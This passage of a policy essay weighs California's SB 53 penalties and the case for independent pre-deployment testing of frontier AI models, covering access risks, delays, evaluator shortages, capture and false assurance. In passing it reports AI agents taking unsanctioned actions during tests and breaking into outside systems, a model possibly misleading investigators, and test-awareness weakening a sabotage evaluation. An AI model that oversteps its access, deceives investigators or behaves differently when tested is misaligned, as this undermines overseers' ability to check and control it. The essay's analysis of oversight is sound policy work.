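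SB 53, as enacted, caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. A company that stood to gain $200 million by breaking the law would not be deterred, even if punishment were certain, unless a court counted more than 200 violations. The FRONTIER Act's proposed fine of up to $1 million per violation per day would take at least 200 days to match that gain for a single violation. California may also be unlikely to detect violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that without requiring outside verification, the state might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

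Judging SB 53 by its fines alone would be a little unfair. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Companies also fear bad publicity and other lawsuits, such as the one California brought against OpenAI under different laws. But a company that hides a result expects to avoid the publicity too, so this pressure also depends on the chance of being caught.

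### Objections to outside testing

Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator with deep access might leak the model itself, trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, held workshops to match each type of access with its risks and with ways to reduce them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Anthropic and the British institute have tried software that lets both sides keep their secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

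Tests run by outsiders can also go wrong. Britain's institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs over four days in July, and some agents reached real systems, though it found no resulting harm (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing the same month. These incidents are a much better reason to require secure test sites for everyone than to leave the tests to companies.

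Delay is a real drawback too, particularly if a rival in another country doesn't have to wait. METR's review of the survey took about nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May, and the model was on sale throughout. Holding every release for that long would keep useful products from people. But auditors can do much of the work without waiting for a release. They can examine a company's security and decision-making once a year, then spend the weeks before a launch on what is new about the model. At present they often get only days, which saves the company time but leaves them little chance of finding anything subtle.

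There are too few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce at perhaps a few hundred people, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. If a law required thorough audits of every company tomorrow, most of the audits would be superficial. This is a reason to start with the largest companies and to bring in people from related trades, such as the security firms that companies already hire to attack their networks. California's legislature has passed SB 813, which would have the state set qualifications for independent verifiers, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

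AI could do some of the checking, but using it creates another conflict of interest. TNW describes an investigation in which one company was the subject, the funder and the provider of the AI model the investigators used. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, because a version of it had taken part in the incident.

Capture is harder to prevent. An evaluator who takes no fee may still soften a finding to keep access to the next model, and fees make this worse. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit put both at risk. In AI, the same small group of people moves between the companies and the organizations that check them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser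 has joined OpenAI. These moves make a pool of evaluators with no ties to any company look unrealistic for now, though they don't suggest that any of these people did anything wrong.

Waiting periods between jobs and limits on how much income comes from one client would help. But very strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand the models, and officials can misuse concerns about ties to companies. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares to lead CAISI, then lost the post after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). It's difficult for outsiders to tell whether the officials were protecting CAISI's independence or reducing it. Politicians as well as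 companies can capture a public body, which is a reason to have more than one checker.

I think the hardest objection to answer is that outside testing gives false assurance. People may take "an independent evaluator found no serious problem" to mean "the model is safe". In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also warned that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its May review relied on similar evidence, which an evaluator who must decide before release doesn't have.

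Evaluators can reduce the misunderstanding by stating how long they had, what they could see and which model they examined. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. METR's May review covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR warns in a footnote that the review doesn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.
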